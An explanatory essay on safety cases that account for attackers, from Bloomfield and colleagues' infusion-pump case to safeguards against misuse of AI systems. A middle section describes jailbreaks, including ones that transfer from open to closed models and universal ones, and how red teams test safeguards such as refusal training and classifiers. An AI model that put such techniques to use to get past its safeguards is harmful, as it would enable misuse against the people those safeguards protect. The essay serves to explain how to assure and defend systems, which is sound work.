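# Safety cases with an attacker in them: from security-informed safety to AI misuse safeguards

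## Safety cases and attackers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A case for a pump in a locked plant room therefore does not cover the same pump on a public street. The definition follows a British defence standard, which the UK Ministry of Defence quotes in its ASEMS guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore platforms, and regulators often want to see one before the system goes into service.

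Most safety cases deal with accidents from causes such as worn parts, power cuts or a tired operator's mistake. Some systems also have to stay safe when someone is trying to make them cause harm. A security-informed safety case also covers deliberate attacks. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud developed one for an industrial device in 2013. More recently, AI developers and researchers have begun to write safeguards cases, whose main claim is that protective measures keep the risk from misuse of an AI system below a stated level.

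### The parts of a safety case

The Alan Turing Institute's *Pouring Your First Cup of TEA*, a tutorial on arguments of this kind, opens with a car sales advisor telling a customer that a car is reliable. The engine develops a fault within a week. The advisor apologises, says that every car goes through a thorough assessment, and provides a replacement, which develops the same fault. The advisor has given no evidence for these claims, and the customer now has two faulty cars as evidence against them.

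Suppose the advisor had to make a proper case. The claim might be that this car will run for a year without an engine failure. The evidence is an inspection report and the warranty records of 2,000 cars with the same engine, ten of which broke down in their first year. The argument is that those records are relevant to this car because its engine comes from the same factory and the customer will drive much as the other owners did. The case also depends on an unchecked assumption that the customer will change the oil on schedule.

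*Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) defines claims as assertions put forward for general acceptance, arguments as the links between evidence and claims, and assumptions as claims without any justification. A top claim such as "the system is adequately secure" is too vague for any test to settle, so the author splits it into subclaims until evidence can support or refute each one directly. The argument is easy to leave out. Tim Kelly, whose 1998 doctoral thesis shaped the field, pointed out that evidence without argument is unexplained. A reader with a folder of test results cannot tell which result supports which claim.

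### Random failure and chosen attack

Ten breakdowns in 2,000 cars is a failure rate of 0.5%. That rate is useful evidence about failures from wear and bad luck, since next year's engines will wear out much as last year's did, but it is no evidence about deliberate sabotage.

Bishop (2015), in *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers, wrote that chance failures form a fairly static list with fairly constant likelihoods, while the list of possible attacks keeps growing and their likelihood is variable and hard to quantify. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", which has to work despite random errors, with "Satan's computer", where an intelligent adversary makes things fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". The second name comes from *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson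 and Needham's paper on cryptographic protocols. These protocols involve only about two to five messages, yet people kept finding bugs in well-known ones years after they were published. They were hard to get right because an opponent could alter the messages at will.

The standard remedy for accidents is redundancy. *Security and safety* (2012), a blog post from the Frama-C project, which makes software-checking tools, explains that extra layers work in safety because the designer faces a "harsh but neutral universe" and can multiply together each layer's small probability of failure.

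When two barriers each fail at random 1 time in 100, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has. If the barriers are independent, the second factor is still 1 in 100, and the product is 1 in 10,000. But if an attacker has found one method that defeats both, each factor becomes 1 and the attacker gets through every time. The test that gave 1 in 100 may have been accurate for random inputs, but the attacker does not choose inputs at random.

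An attacker can also keep trying. Somebody who tries the two barriers 10,000 times, with a fresh 1-in-10,000 chance each time, has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the method that worked is repeatable, it will work again, both for the attacker and for anyone they tell. So for a barrier that faces attackers, a failure rate is less useful than an estimate of how much work it takes to find a method, and how many people will either do that work or hear about the result. A safety case covers this in an attacker model, a set of stated assumptions about who might attack or misuse the system, and with what skill, money, time and access. The model goes out of date as attackers become more capable. Netkachova and Bloomfield warn that this weakens security controls, which can shorten the working life of equipment that has not worn at all.

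McDermott, Kim and Froscher (2003), in *Merging Paradigms of Survivability and Security*, call the two kinds of trouble gremlins and hard intruders. A gremlin can strike any component at any time, without skill or purpose, and usually damages each component independently. A hard intruder has valuable aims, high skill, plenty of resources and little aversion to risk, and designs the attack around the assumptions of the defence. If the defence relies on spare components, the intruder repeats the attack on each one. If it relies on switching to a new configuration, the intruder adapts. McDermott and colleagues also point out that spare copies of a file protect against someone who destroys it but not against someone who reads it. This limitation matters a good deal for AI systems that hold dangerous knowledge.

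Researchers disagree about how far probability applies in this setting. *The Notion of Security Risk*, a book chapter on how standards treat cybersecurity, argues that the notion of probability is misplaced there. McDermott and colleagues give it a smaller role, in describing the rate at which intruders arrive. By contrast, Driscoll (2016), a Honeywell engineer, argues in *The Intertwining of Safety and Security* that designers working to the strictest reliability targets must already plan for combinations of natural faults so unlikely that accident and attack look the same. But Driscoll makes an exception for coordinated attacks on independent components, as in the two-barrier case above.

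### Attacked systems and misused systems

Netkachova and Bloomfield distinguish safety, which protects the environment from the system, from security, which protects the system from the environment. When an attacker subverts a device, a security failure becomes a safety failure. On 23 December 2015, for example, intruders got into the computers of several regional power distributors in Ukraine, disconnected 30 substations and cut off about 80,000 customers, while another part of the operation disabled the phone systems.

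With an AI assistant, the attacker can be the user. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long account of Google DeepMind's safety plans, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing the AI system to take actions that cause harm, against the developer's intent. For example, a user might ask for help breaking into a hospital's network, get a competent answer, and use it to cause damage there, even though the assistant worked as its makers built it. In Netkachova and Bloomfield's terms, this is a safety problem because the environment needs protection from the system, but it also involves the kind of adversary that security engineers worry about. The paper distinguishes misuse from mistakes, which involve no adversary and which ordinary safety engineering can largely address, and from misalignment, where the AI system itself is the adversary.

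The difference affects what a safety case has to show. A power company can try to keep intruders out, but someone who misuses an AI assistant may have an ordinary customer account and wants the same ability that other customers pay for. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps attackers as well as the people who fix those flaws. Refusing every request would make the assistant harmless, as Shah and colleagues remark, but also unhelpful.

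The harm also depends on what the attacker could have done anyway. Uplift is how much more harm an attacker can do, or how much more likely they are to succeed, with an AI system than without it. An answer that any search engine would return gives very little uplift. The attacker's alternatives also include other developers' models. Shah and colleagues note that if only one company puts good safeguards in place, an adversary can switch to a less secure system.

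The two situations overlap in a jailbreak, a way of prompting an AI system that gets past its safeguards. The attacker subverts the safeguards, while the model behind them works as built. Jailbreaks can also transfer between models. Shah and colleagues describe an automatic search that used only openly available models and produced text that worked against closed ones. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request.

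### The inability argument

The simplest safety argument is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to help much in causing the harm, even without safeguards. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) list it alongside control arguments (the measures around the system prevent the harm), trustworthiness arguments (the system could cause the harm but reliably will not) and deference arguments (credible AI advisers vouch for the system). They expect developers to move from inability arguments to the other three, in that order, as systems become more powerful.

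In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out the first detailed version of the inability argument, for cyber attacks. Their top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. They set no numerical limit on risk because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a quantity of risk. They then divide the claim into one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the second relies on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

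For conventional attacks, the developer writes a set of risk models, each with a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In Goemans and colleagues' worked example, the AI system uplifts a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. "Uplift" here means, more narrowly than usual, that the system helps the non-expert perform at the level of a higher tier of attacker, a cybersecurity apprentice or above. The developer needs to examine only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI system too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones.

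A developer cannot reasonably test this on a real power grid, so the next step substitutes proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system. Trials with people, or expert estimates, set the score that an apprentice would reach. A test can then settle the lowest-level claim in the safety case, which is that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on a set of vulnerability-discovery tasks.

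Each step down from "no unacceptable risk" to a test score depends on a side-claim, such as that the exercises resemble real vulnerability hunting. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are ways a step could be wrong. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on, or they might fail to bring out everything the model can do. Ruling out the second problem requires an attacker model, even though the argument seems to concern only the AI model, because a skilled attacker will add tools and better prompts and evaluators have to try comparably hard. Shah and colleagues cite work that raised a model's results on one cyber benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, written-out reasoning and other techniques. A state may also own private collections of vulnerabilities that no evaluator has. Goemans and colleagues would allow for this with cautious thresholds,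 though they give no rule for how cautious. They also concede that a lack of reliable data from trials with people makes an inability case less credible.

The UK AI Security Institute helped to write the template, and its short companion piece, *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, observes that people already make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. Confidence in the argument should fall as a model's scores approach the threshold, because it then matters more whether the tests capture the model's real ability and whether the threshold is in the right place. In 2024 developers relied largely on inability arguments. The strongest models of 2026 are well past the apprentice baseline, so developers can no longer use the cyber version of the argument for them.

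### When inability runs out

Shah and colleagues build this change into their plan for misuse. While a model is below the capability threshold, its developer can write an inability safety case from the results of dangerous-capability tests. Past the threshold, the developer needs a mitigation-based control safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. They call this type "red teamed" in their summary, and a red team is a group the developer hires or rewards for trying to defeat the safeguards. The developer uses capability tests to find out whether safeguards are necessary and red teaming to assess whether they are sufficient.

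The basic argument is that if the developer's own people cannot get dangerous help out of the system, outsiders cannot either. Shah and colleagues call this naive, since a real attacker may put in much more effort. To compensate, they would give the red team full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosen the settings to make the system easier to attack. They would also keep the red team separate from the people who build the defences. Red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues wanted more research on how that difficulty relates to overall risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) tries to supply that link for an AI assistant.

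The categories are not quite settled. Clymer and colleagues treat robustness to jailbreaks as a form of trustworthiness, whereas Shah and colleagues put the training that produces it in the control case. A safeguards case, as the term is used here, covers both. The AI Security Institute expects safeguards arguments to keep relying on some inability claims, which are claims about what the model cannot do.

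The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from models. More broadly, a safeguard is any measure that stops or discourages harmful use, and developers have several to choose from:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests.
- Classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block or flag the harmful ones.
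- In later review of logs, staff or automated tools look back over past conversations for signs of misuse that nobody caught at the time.
- Account enforcement means identity checks, warnings, suspensions, bans and reports to authorities for users who appear to be misusing the system.
- Trusted access gives vetted users a version of the model with fewer restrictions.
- Bounties pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, and patching changes the safeguards so that the reported method stops working.

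Shah and colleagues doubt that training alone can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. They point to image classifiers, where resisting deliberately misleading inputs remains a largely unsolved problem after a decade and over 9,000 papers. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can often remove its safeguards by training it further. So they recommend security for the weights and several layers of detection, because different techniques fail in "somewhat decorrelated" ways. If the failures were fully independent, a developer could multiply their probabilities, as with the two barriers. That calculation isn't valid if the same jailbreak can defeat both the refusal training and the classifier. Shah and colleagues found that research on combining such techniques had not yet quantified the benefit.

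## The security-informed case for an industrial device

In their 2013 paper, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud take a safety case that assumes no attacker and work out which parts have to change if there is one. Their example is a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate. The method is for organisations that need to amend an existing safety case. Bloomfield and his colleagues contrast this with work in avionics, where engineers were trying to build a combined safety and security approach from scratch.

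Bloomfield and colleagues argue that safety systems now run on commodity hardware and software and communicate over standard network protocols, and that the "air gap" said to separate them from outside networks is often a myth. Engineers had often assumed that malware couldn't affect a safety system with custom-made hardware and software, or that attackers couldn't get across the air gap.

### The original claim tree

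The top claim is that the deployed device delivers its service "OK". This might mean that it does what it is supposed to do, that people can operate it, and that it is safe. In the tree below, the indented claims support the claim above them:

- The deployed device delivers its service.
  - It does so now.
    - Its users have the right training.
    - Its configuration is right.
      - The device was in order at purchase.
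        - An example of the device passed an evaluation by the supplier, the user or a third party.
          - It has the necessary safety properties, with a correct specification and a correct implementation.
          - Its developers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards.
          - Its design keeps the risks of deployment low.
        - The supply chain delivers a device equivalent to that example.
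  - It will go on doing so in future.
    - The device, or another system that it alerts, detects and responds to events such as component failures.

The "now" branch works backwards from the pump on the hospital ward to the factory. Nobody has tested that pump as thoroughly as the example in the laboratory, so confidence in it depends on the claim that the two are equivalent. Bloomfield and colleagues call this claim tricky to support when a digital system has undergone "small" changes. For instance, a new software version may look like a minor update but behave differently in a rare situation.

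The tree covers only the behaviour of the device. A full justification would also show that it complies with standards and legislation.

### What an attacker changes

The review has four steps, which the engineers repeat as the design changes. They write the safety case as claims, arguments and evidence, and ask how security could affect each claim. Then they look for security controls that could help support the claim, and check how those controls would affect the system's architecture and implementation.

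The top claim already depends on the device's environment, but safety cases often leave the environment implicit. Bloomfield and colleagues consider that inadequate once there are attackers, and want the case to include an explicit attacker model and state whether it relies on perimeter security that someone else provides. A pump manufacturer might, for example, rely on a hospital firewall it has never seen. AI developers also need an attacker model, to specify which misusers their safeguards are meant to stop.

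The revised tree also has a claim about confidentiality. Security specialists usually divide their subject into availability, integrity and confidentiality. A safety case already deals with the first two, since a pump that stops or gives the wrong dose is unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues give two reasons for adding the third: a system may hold information that is valuable in itself, such as a control algorithm, and other information, including product details and the list of tools the developers use, could help someone plan an attack. The theft of a design file doesn't immediately harm patients, but it may make a later attack on the pump much easier. The claim therefore has to cover the manufacturer's offices as well as the product.

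Another new claim is that the deployed service does not facilitate attacks on itself or others. An intruder could use a pump to get into the hospital's network while the pump was still delivering the right dose. The original top claim would still be true, but the hospital would be in serious trouble. This change is the 2013 case's closest parallel to the misuse of an AI assistant.

The claim about the future originally covered only benign events. Bloomfield and colleagues add malicious ones, with measures to prevent and respond to them, and they want engineers to review the claim over different time bands because the threat will change. Choudhary (2018), in *The Role of Safety Risk Management in the UK Rail Industry*, explains that a railway safety case normally stays valid while the system keeps its original configuration. But the case can lapse without any change to the equipment if a new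 group of attackers appears or someone discovers a vulnerability years after installation. Choudhary's example is the encryption that protects critical train data sent over trackside Wi-Fi, which may be strong enough today and useless later.

The claims about configuration and training keep their wording but need more detail beneath them. A second person might have to check a pump's settings independently, fewer people might have access to the configuration tools, and training would include security awareness.

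The wording of the supply-chain claim also stays the same. Bloomfield and colleagues call it particularly significant for security but say little about why. It is probably because sampling works much less well against an attacker. If manufacturing faults make some pumps differ from the evaluated example, inspecting a random sample will probably reveal a common fault. An attacker can alter only the pumps going to one hospital, and can design the alteration to pass the usual inspection. The evaluation would still be accurate for the original example but would no longer apply to that hospital's pumps.

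Further down, the safety properties expand to include security functions, which can conflict with reliability and availability. A pump that locks after several wrong passwords will keep out some intruders but may also keep out a nurse in an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues expect some compromises, as well as more verification work to show that the critical functions do not depend on other software that might fail.

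The claim about vulnerabilities originally covered only the product. The revised tree adds vulnerabilities in the product's lifecycle and in the organisations that handle it, so the case also has to address threats to the evidence itself. Safety standards already require engineers to justify their trust in the tools they use. Engineers now also have to consider whether an attacker might use a tool to insert malicious code or suppress findings. If one compromised tool produced all the test reports, more clean reports from it add no assurance. One remedy in the paper is to map each claim and piece of evidence to the organisation responsible for it, and to draw the boundaries between organisations on the diagram of the case.

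Finally, the claim about design grows to cover supply, configuration, user interaction, use and storage. As the work proceeds, engineers could replace it with more specific claims, for example that they have implemented certain security controls or removed a risky feature.

### Why the likelihoods change

Bloomfield and colleagues say that the hazards stay the same under attack, but judgements about how likely they are to lead to an accident may change. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines both hazard and risk in its staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"*. A hazard is something that can cause adverse effects, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that it will do so, together with a measure of the effect.

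One hazard of an infusion pump is an overdose. Suppose an overdose requires the motor to run too fast and the alarm to fail at the same time. A safety engineer with good failure data for both parts might judge that combination too unlikely to matter, but an attacker who controls the pump's software might be able to cause both together. The existing list of hazards remains useful because the hazard and the harm to the patient are the same, but the engineer has to reconsider the combinations that earlier analysis dismissed.

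The paper isn't quite consistent about this, since it also calls the confidentiality problems "new hazards". The claim holds best for physical harm to the patient. Information leaks are a different kind of loss, and there was no reason to list them in the original analysis.

*Cyber Security and the UK's current regulatory approach*, a set of HSE slides by Lea, makes a similar comparison. In the process industries, risk depends on likelihood and consequence. Where there is malicious intent, Lea lists threat, vulnerability, the attractiveness of the target, the attacker's capability and consequence. The first four replace the single judgement of likelihood. Attractiveness has no equivalent in ordinary reliability work. A pump in a military hospital wears out no faster than the same model elsewhere, but more people may want to attack it.

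An attacker can also exploit the safety measures. In their 2016 article, Netkachova and Bloomfield point out that many railway and power systems stop when something goes wrong, so they are relatively easy to put out of service. Choudhary describes how a cyber-attack on the power supply could leave trains in their "safe state" inside a tunnel with inadequate ventilation, where passengers might start to get out. Each system has behaved as described in its safety case, but together they have created a danger. Stopping an infusion pump may also be unsafe if the patient needs the drug continuously.

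### Threats within and beyond the design basis

An engineer can't protect a device against every imaginable attacker, so the safety case needs to state which attackers it covers. The nuclear industry uses a design basis threat, which describes the capabilities of insiders and outsiders who might try to steal radioactive material or sabotage a site. The operator designs its physical protection to meet that threat, and evaluators use the same description, according to *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*, a short explanation by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

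Bloomfield and colleagues use the idea to define two types of resilience. Type 1 is resilience to the threats and events in the design basis, and engineers can express it in familiar terms such as fault tolerance and availability. Type 2 is resilience to everything beyond the design basis, including threats that nobody has thought of and known threats that the designers considered not credible or ignored for some other reason. The authors say traditional safety methods address Type 1, and they regard Type 2 as the harder challenge.

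They don't explain how to set the boundary. For nuclear sites, the IAEA does so in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). The authorities first assess threats nationally, then pick out the adversaries who could cause unacceptable harm and may have the motive. They group these adversaries into types and list the attributes of each. Then they adjust the result for policy reasons, tailor it to particular facilities and finalize it.

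Two of the IAEA's rules would be useful for any attacker model. The first is that the authorities should not leave out an adversary on the grounds that the present defences would stop them, because an operator who saw no such adversary in the design basis might later remove those defences. A manufacturer of infusion pumps would make this mistake if it assumed that attackers have no network access because the hospital has a firewall, and then used that assumption to show that the pump needs no protection of its own. The second rule is that the authorities should not combine the most extreme attributes of several adversaries into one, because the combination has to be realistic.

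The boundary is partly a matter of policy. The IAEA allows authorities to assume stronger adversaries out of caution, or weaker ones because of cost. Above a chosen level of capability, the state takes primary responsibility for protection, and the operator may only have to assist. So a nuclear site can meet its design basis threat and still be vulnerable to adversaries whom the state has agreed to deal with. The 2013 paper doesn't say who would have that responsibility for an infusion pump.

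The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months, or sooner if an event changes it. Outsiders may not be able to check the resulting assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power plants to defend against its design basis threats, but most of its threat analysis is not public, as the NRC's *Threat Assessment* states. Publishing details of the assumed attacker could help a real one, but keeping them secret means outsiders must take part of the safety case on trust.

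For threats beyond the boundary, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest an explicit claim about resilience, to emphasise adaptation and recovery. Their revised tree has no such claim, although its claim about detecting and responding to malicious events partly covers resilience. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) say more firmly that operators must plan how to recover, because design basis threats are difficult to understand and many embedded systems are attractive targets. For a pump, that might mean the ward keeps a manual way of giving the drug and staff practise using it.

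### Assessing the risks and choosing controls

To find out which attacks matter, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a risk assessment in eight steps. It draws on work that Adelard, the consultancy where Bloomfield and Stroud were based, had done on large infrastructure systems. The assessors proceed as follows, going back to earlier steps when they need to:

1. Describe the system, its services, its assets and its surroundings, agree the scope with the people concerned, and collect any existing analyses such as a safety case.
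2. Identify the sources of threat and the ways in which they might act.
3. Adjust the models of the system so that they have enough detail for those scenarios.
4. Carry out a preliminary risk analysis of the architecture, covering consequences, vulnerabilities, causes and existing protections, and note where data are missing.
5. Work out specific attack scenarios, concentrating on large consequences and on differences from the existing system.
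6. Match the sources of threat to the attack scenarios and rank the possible consequences by level of risk.
7. Review the layers of defence, test how far the results depend on uncertain inputs, ask whether the design basis threats are appropriate, and identify further controls.
8. Report the results to each audience in suitable detail.

The team builds the safety case in parallel, so that a newly found attack can lead to a new claim while the design can still change. Because the assessors reconsider the design basis threats in step 7, they can revise the initial attacker model. But the ranking in step 6 requires a level of risk for each attack. The paper gives no scale or formula for it, so two competent teams could follow all eight steps and rank the same attacks differently.

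Once the assessors know which attacks matter, they choose measures against them. Bloomfield and colleagues take these from a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and show which controls apply to two of the claims. They list five for the top claim, including a system security plan, a risk assessment and configuration management by the developer. They list ten for the claim that the configuration is right. Some of these concern access, such as giving each user only the privileges the job requires and dividing sensitive duties between people. Others concern the configuration itself, such as recording a baseline, controlling changes to it and switching off unneeded functions.

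With this mapping, the same control can support a claim and help to show compliance with a security standard. The team was also developing a questionnaire tool that would feed answers about compliance straight into a safety case. But a control may be in place and still not stop an attacker. A hospital may have a sound procedure for managing accounts and records proving that staff follow it, while an intruder can still trick a member of staff into giving away a password. The published mapping also leaves out the supply chain and malicious events after deployment, both of which the authors list among the areas that need more scrutiny.

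The paper does not measure how well any device resists attack. It includes no penetration test, no estimate of the time or skill a break-in would take, and no real product. Bloomfield and colleagues call the example a simple skeleton and say that a real case would need more careful justification of every claim. They planned to study a realistic system next. Engineers later used the approach on industrial systems and disputed how far safety and security arguments should merge.

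An attack test needs an argument that connects it to the real system, so tests alone would not have filled the gap. Netkachova and Bloomfield cite Hugo Teso, who in 2013 used a flight simulator to argue that an Android phone could hijack an aircraft. In their view, a proper security-informed case would show that the simulated conditions were unrealistic and that the attack would not work on certified flight systems. The same scrutiny should apply when a pump withstands a week of attempts by two testers, since real attackers may try harder.

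### ALARP under attack

For Bloomfield and colleagues, a case is meant to show that people understand a system's risks and have reduced them to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The British test for this comes from the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of a workplace weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

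ALARP is therefore weighted towards safety, so a precaution can be compulsory even when it costs more than the benefit it brings. How much more is a matter of judgement. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has no formula for it, but starts from a factor of 10 for high risks, as it explains in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024).

Bloomfield and colleagues expect it to be "problematical" to show that security risks are ALARP, but they don't argue the point. A rough calculation shows one difficulty. Suppose a £500,000 change to a railway system would stop one kind of attack for 20 years, and each successful attack would kill one person. Choudhary quotes a 2016 rail industry figure of £1,826,000 for the value of preventing a fatality. If we multiply this by ONR's factor of 10, the operator should be willing to spend up to £18.26 million for each expected death avoided.

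If the attack would otherwise succeed once in 100 years on average, the change prevents 0.2 expected deaths over its life. The spending limit is then about £3.65 million, and the operator has to make the change. If the attack would succeed once in 10,000 years, the limit is about £36,500, and the operator can refuse. For a new kind of attack, there may be no records to show which rate is closer to the truth.

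How long the benefit lasts is just as uncertain. If attackers find a way round the change after two years, the higher limit falls from £3.65 million to about £365,000, and the £500,000 change is no longer compulsory. They may also switch to another weakness straight away, and then the change would prevent fewer deaths than the calculation assumes. The value of fixing one weakness depends on how many others remain, so an engineer can't safely assess each control on its own.

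ONR does not use its risk-informed framework for security decisions because, it writes, the actions of an "intelligent adversary" do not lend themselves to numerical risk estimation as many safety concerns do. It instead makes a qualitative judgement based on the state's assessment of the threat, the attractiveness and vulnerability of the targets, the characteristics of the material and facilities, and the possible consequences.

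Choudhary sees no reason why security engineers cannot work to ALARP and calls for a robust cost-benefit analysis of cyber-security measures, but also concludes that probability cannot be applied to IT security. Choudhary instead suggests graded levels of security, similar to the integrity levels that safety engineers use. These levels could help an operator decide how much protection a system needs, but they would not supply the expected number of deaths avoided, which a cost-benefit analysis of the kind described above requires.

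ALARP doesn't always require a calculation, though. ONR describes the test as primarily qualitative in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its guide for inspectors. The test is to ask what more the operator could do to reduce the risk, and why the operator should not do it. In most cases HSE inspectors compare the operator's precautions with accepted good practice. ONR says good practice can also inform security duties, but helps less in novel or unusual circumstances.

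Good practice for industrial cyber security exists, but it changes. According to HSE's *Cyber security*, HSE published OG86, its guidance for inspectors, in March 2017 and trialled it in inspections between November 2017 and May 2018. In October 2025, two HSE inspectors described a change of benchmark to the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards in a talk, *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (Evans and Buttrick, 2025).

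HSE accepts that it may not be reasonably practicable to bring old plant up to modern standards, but it expects stronger controls when evidence shows that a hazard is riskier than people thought. Both principles can apply to an old pump with unchanged software, because new attack methods increase the risk while redesigning the pump remains expensive.

The trade-offs that Bloomfield and colleagues mention raise a further difficulty. The usual test weighs a risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, but a security control may also create another risk to the same patient. With the password lock on the pump, the hospital would have to compare the chance of an attack with the chance that a nurse can't get in quickly enough. It might be able to estimate the delays from ward trials, but it would have no comparable figures for attacks.

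So the authors' pessimism is justified for some controls but overstated for others. If every pump leaves the factory with the same default password, the manufacturer can fix this inexpensively and should do so without needing to estimate the probability of an attack. The decision is harder when a change is expensive or creates safety problems of its own, and protects against a capable attacker who may never appear. It then depends largely on the attacker model, which the 2013 case has a place for but doesn't specify.

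## Joining safety and security arguments in practice

The 2013 method for industrial devices starts with an existing safety case and adds the attacker to it. For a new product, a company can instead write one argument that covers both accidents and attacks, or ask safety and security engineers for separate arguments and compare them periodically.

The choice matters because a measure can pass one team's checks and invalidate the other's results. Suppose a car's brakes must respond within 100 milliseconds of the driver pressing the pedal, and they take 90 in tests. The security team then adds a check that each braking command is genuine, which takes 20 milliseconds. The brakes now respond only to genuine commands, but they take 110 milliseconds, which is over the limit. At 30 metres a second, the added delay means the car travels another 60 centimetres before it starts to slow down.

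*From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, also uses braking systems as its example. Car engineers often analyse hazards under one standard (ISO 26262) and threats under another (ISO 21434), and the resulting requirements may interact badly.

### Software updates for cars

In 2018, researchers at McMaster University in Canada published a joint assurance case for over-the-air updates, in which a manufacturer sends new software to cars remotely. An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but can cover other properties, such as security. Updates suit a joint case because a corrupted file and a forged one can both leave a car with faulty software. The researchers based the safety side on ISO 26262 and the security side on SAE J3061, a cybersecurity guidebook for vehicles, and gave both sides equal status.

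In the 2023 follow-up, *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues report that the case helped them find a vulnerability in the implementation of Uptane, a framework for securing vehicle updates. This counts in favour of the joint case, but they don't describe the flaw or say whether separate analyses would have missed it, so it's hard to know how much integration helped.

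The McMaster group later began to doubt that safety and security should be treated as equals, because malicious acts can bypass a system's safety measures. Their follow-up therefore starts with a safety case and looks for the places where malicious intent would break it. Its example is a fast-food coffee cup, which has no software, so the method isn't limited to cyber attacks.

The top claim is that the cup is safe in its intended environment and uses. It rests on claims about the cup's requirements, design, production and storage, and on an assumption that the cup contains no toxic material, which lets the analysis focus on burns. Reviewers work down the case level by level and mark whatever malicious intent could affect. The assumption about toxic material fails early in the review, because someone could deliberately contaminate the cups.

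All four claims in the storage branch also need attention. One is that the cups are adequately protected before a restaurant puts them out. In the original case, this claim rests on keeping moisture, pressure and toxic substances away from the cups, printing storage instructions on the packages, and checking the store every week. Bandur and colleagues note that all of these rely on "humans doing the right thing", which can't be assumed of an attacker.

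The simplest repair is to add security claims alongside the safety claims, such as that access to the store is restricted and monitored, that the packages resist tampering, and that the people with access have been vetted. Bandur and colleagues consider this workable but unsatisfactory. It keeps the safety and security arguments separate within the same case, which duplicates work and makes it less likely that anyone will examine how they interact.

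So they rewrite the claims together. The original safety claims were about cups, but an attacker would have to get into a package, so the new claims are about packages. A restricted and monitored store must now protect the packages from moisture, pressure and toxic substances, whether exposure happens "by accident or malicious action". At least two people carry out the weekly check, because a single checker might be the person who tampered with the cups. The checkers' names go into a record that nobody can alter.

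This produces a joint argument, but it includes security only where it affects safety. Bandur and colleagues say that the method is not a full security analysis. Applied to car updates, it could miss the theft of drivers' personal data, because that theft might leave every safety claim intact. The method also depends on the assumptions being written down in the original safety case. If the cup's safety case had never mentioned toxic material, there would have been nothing to mark.

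To catch such gaps, Bandur and colleagues propose that an independent team look for hazards the first team missed. They left for future work a comparison with the older approach, which treats safety and security as equals.

### Joint hazard analysis

Engineers can also consider safety and security together before they write the argument, while working out what could go wrong. PAS 11281, a British code of practice from 2018, covers the effect of security on safety in connected vehicles. Under the code, security concerns may change where engineers draw the system's boundary, which other systems they treat as relevant to safety, who needs to be involved, and whether the design's safety assumptions are valid.

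In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher describe a seven-step risk assessment and try out the fourth step on a self-driving research vehicle. They use a hazard and operability study, or Hazop, in which a team asks what would happen if each data flow in a design deviated from what the designers intended. The security-informed version includes malicious acts among the possible causes of a deviation and adds security experts to the team. Bloomfield and colleagues assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge, because once a car is on sale, an attacker can buy one and practise on it.

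One hazard the team found was that the vehicle might make too many emergency stops, since it stops whenever its advanced cruise control fails. The hazard log lists both a hardware fault and a security-related cause. The team recommended checking that the camera feed is live and that the image is good enough, which could help with both causes. Separate teams might have recommended different checks, or each might have assumed that the other was dealing with the problem.

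The vehicle was a research prototype not built to automotive standards, so a production car might give different results. Bloomfield and colleagues expect industry to find the code challenging. A sister code for railways is available from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). Both codes are mainly for safety engineers who need to know how security affects their existing work, but they also include a route through the documents for security specialists.

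### A bought-in device in a nuclear plant

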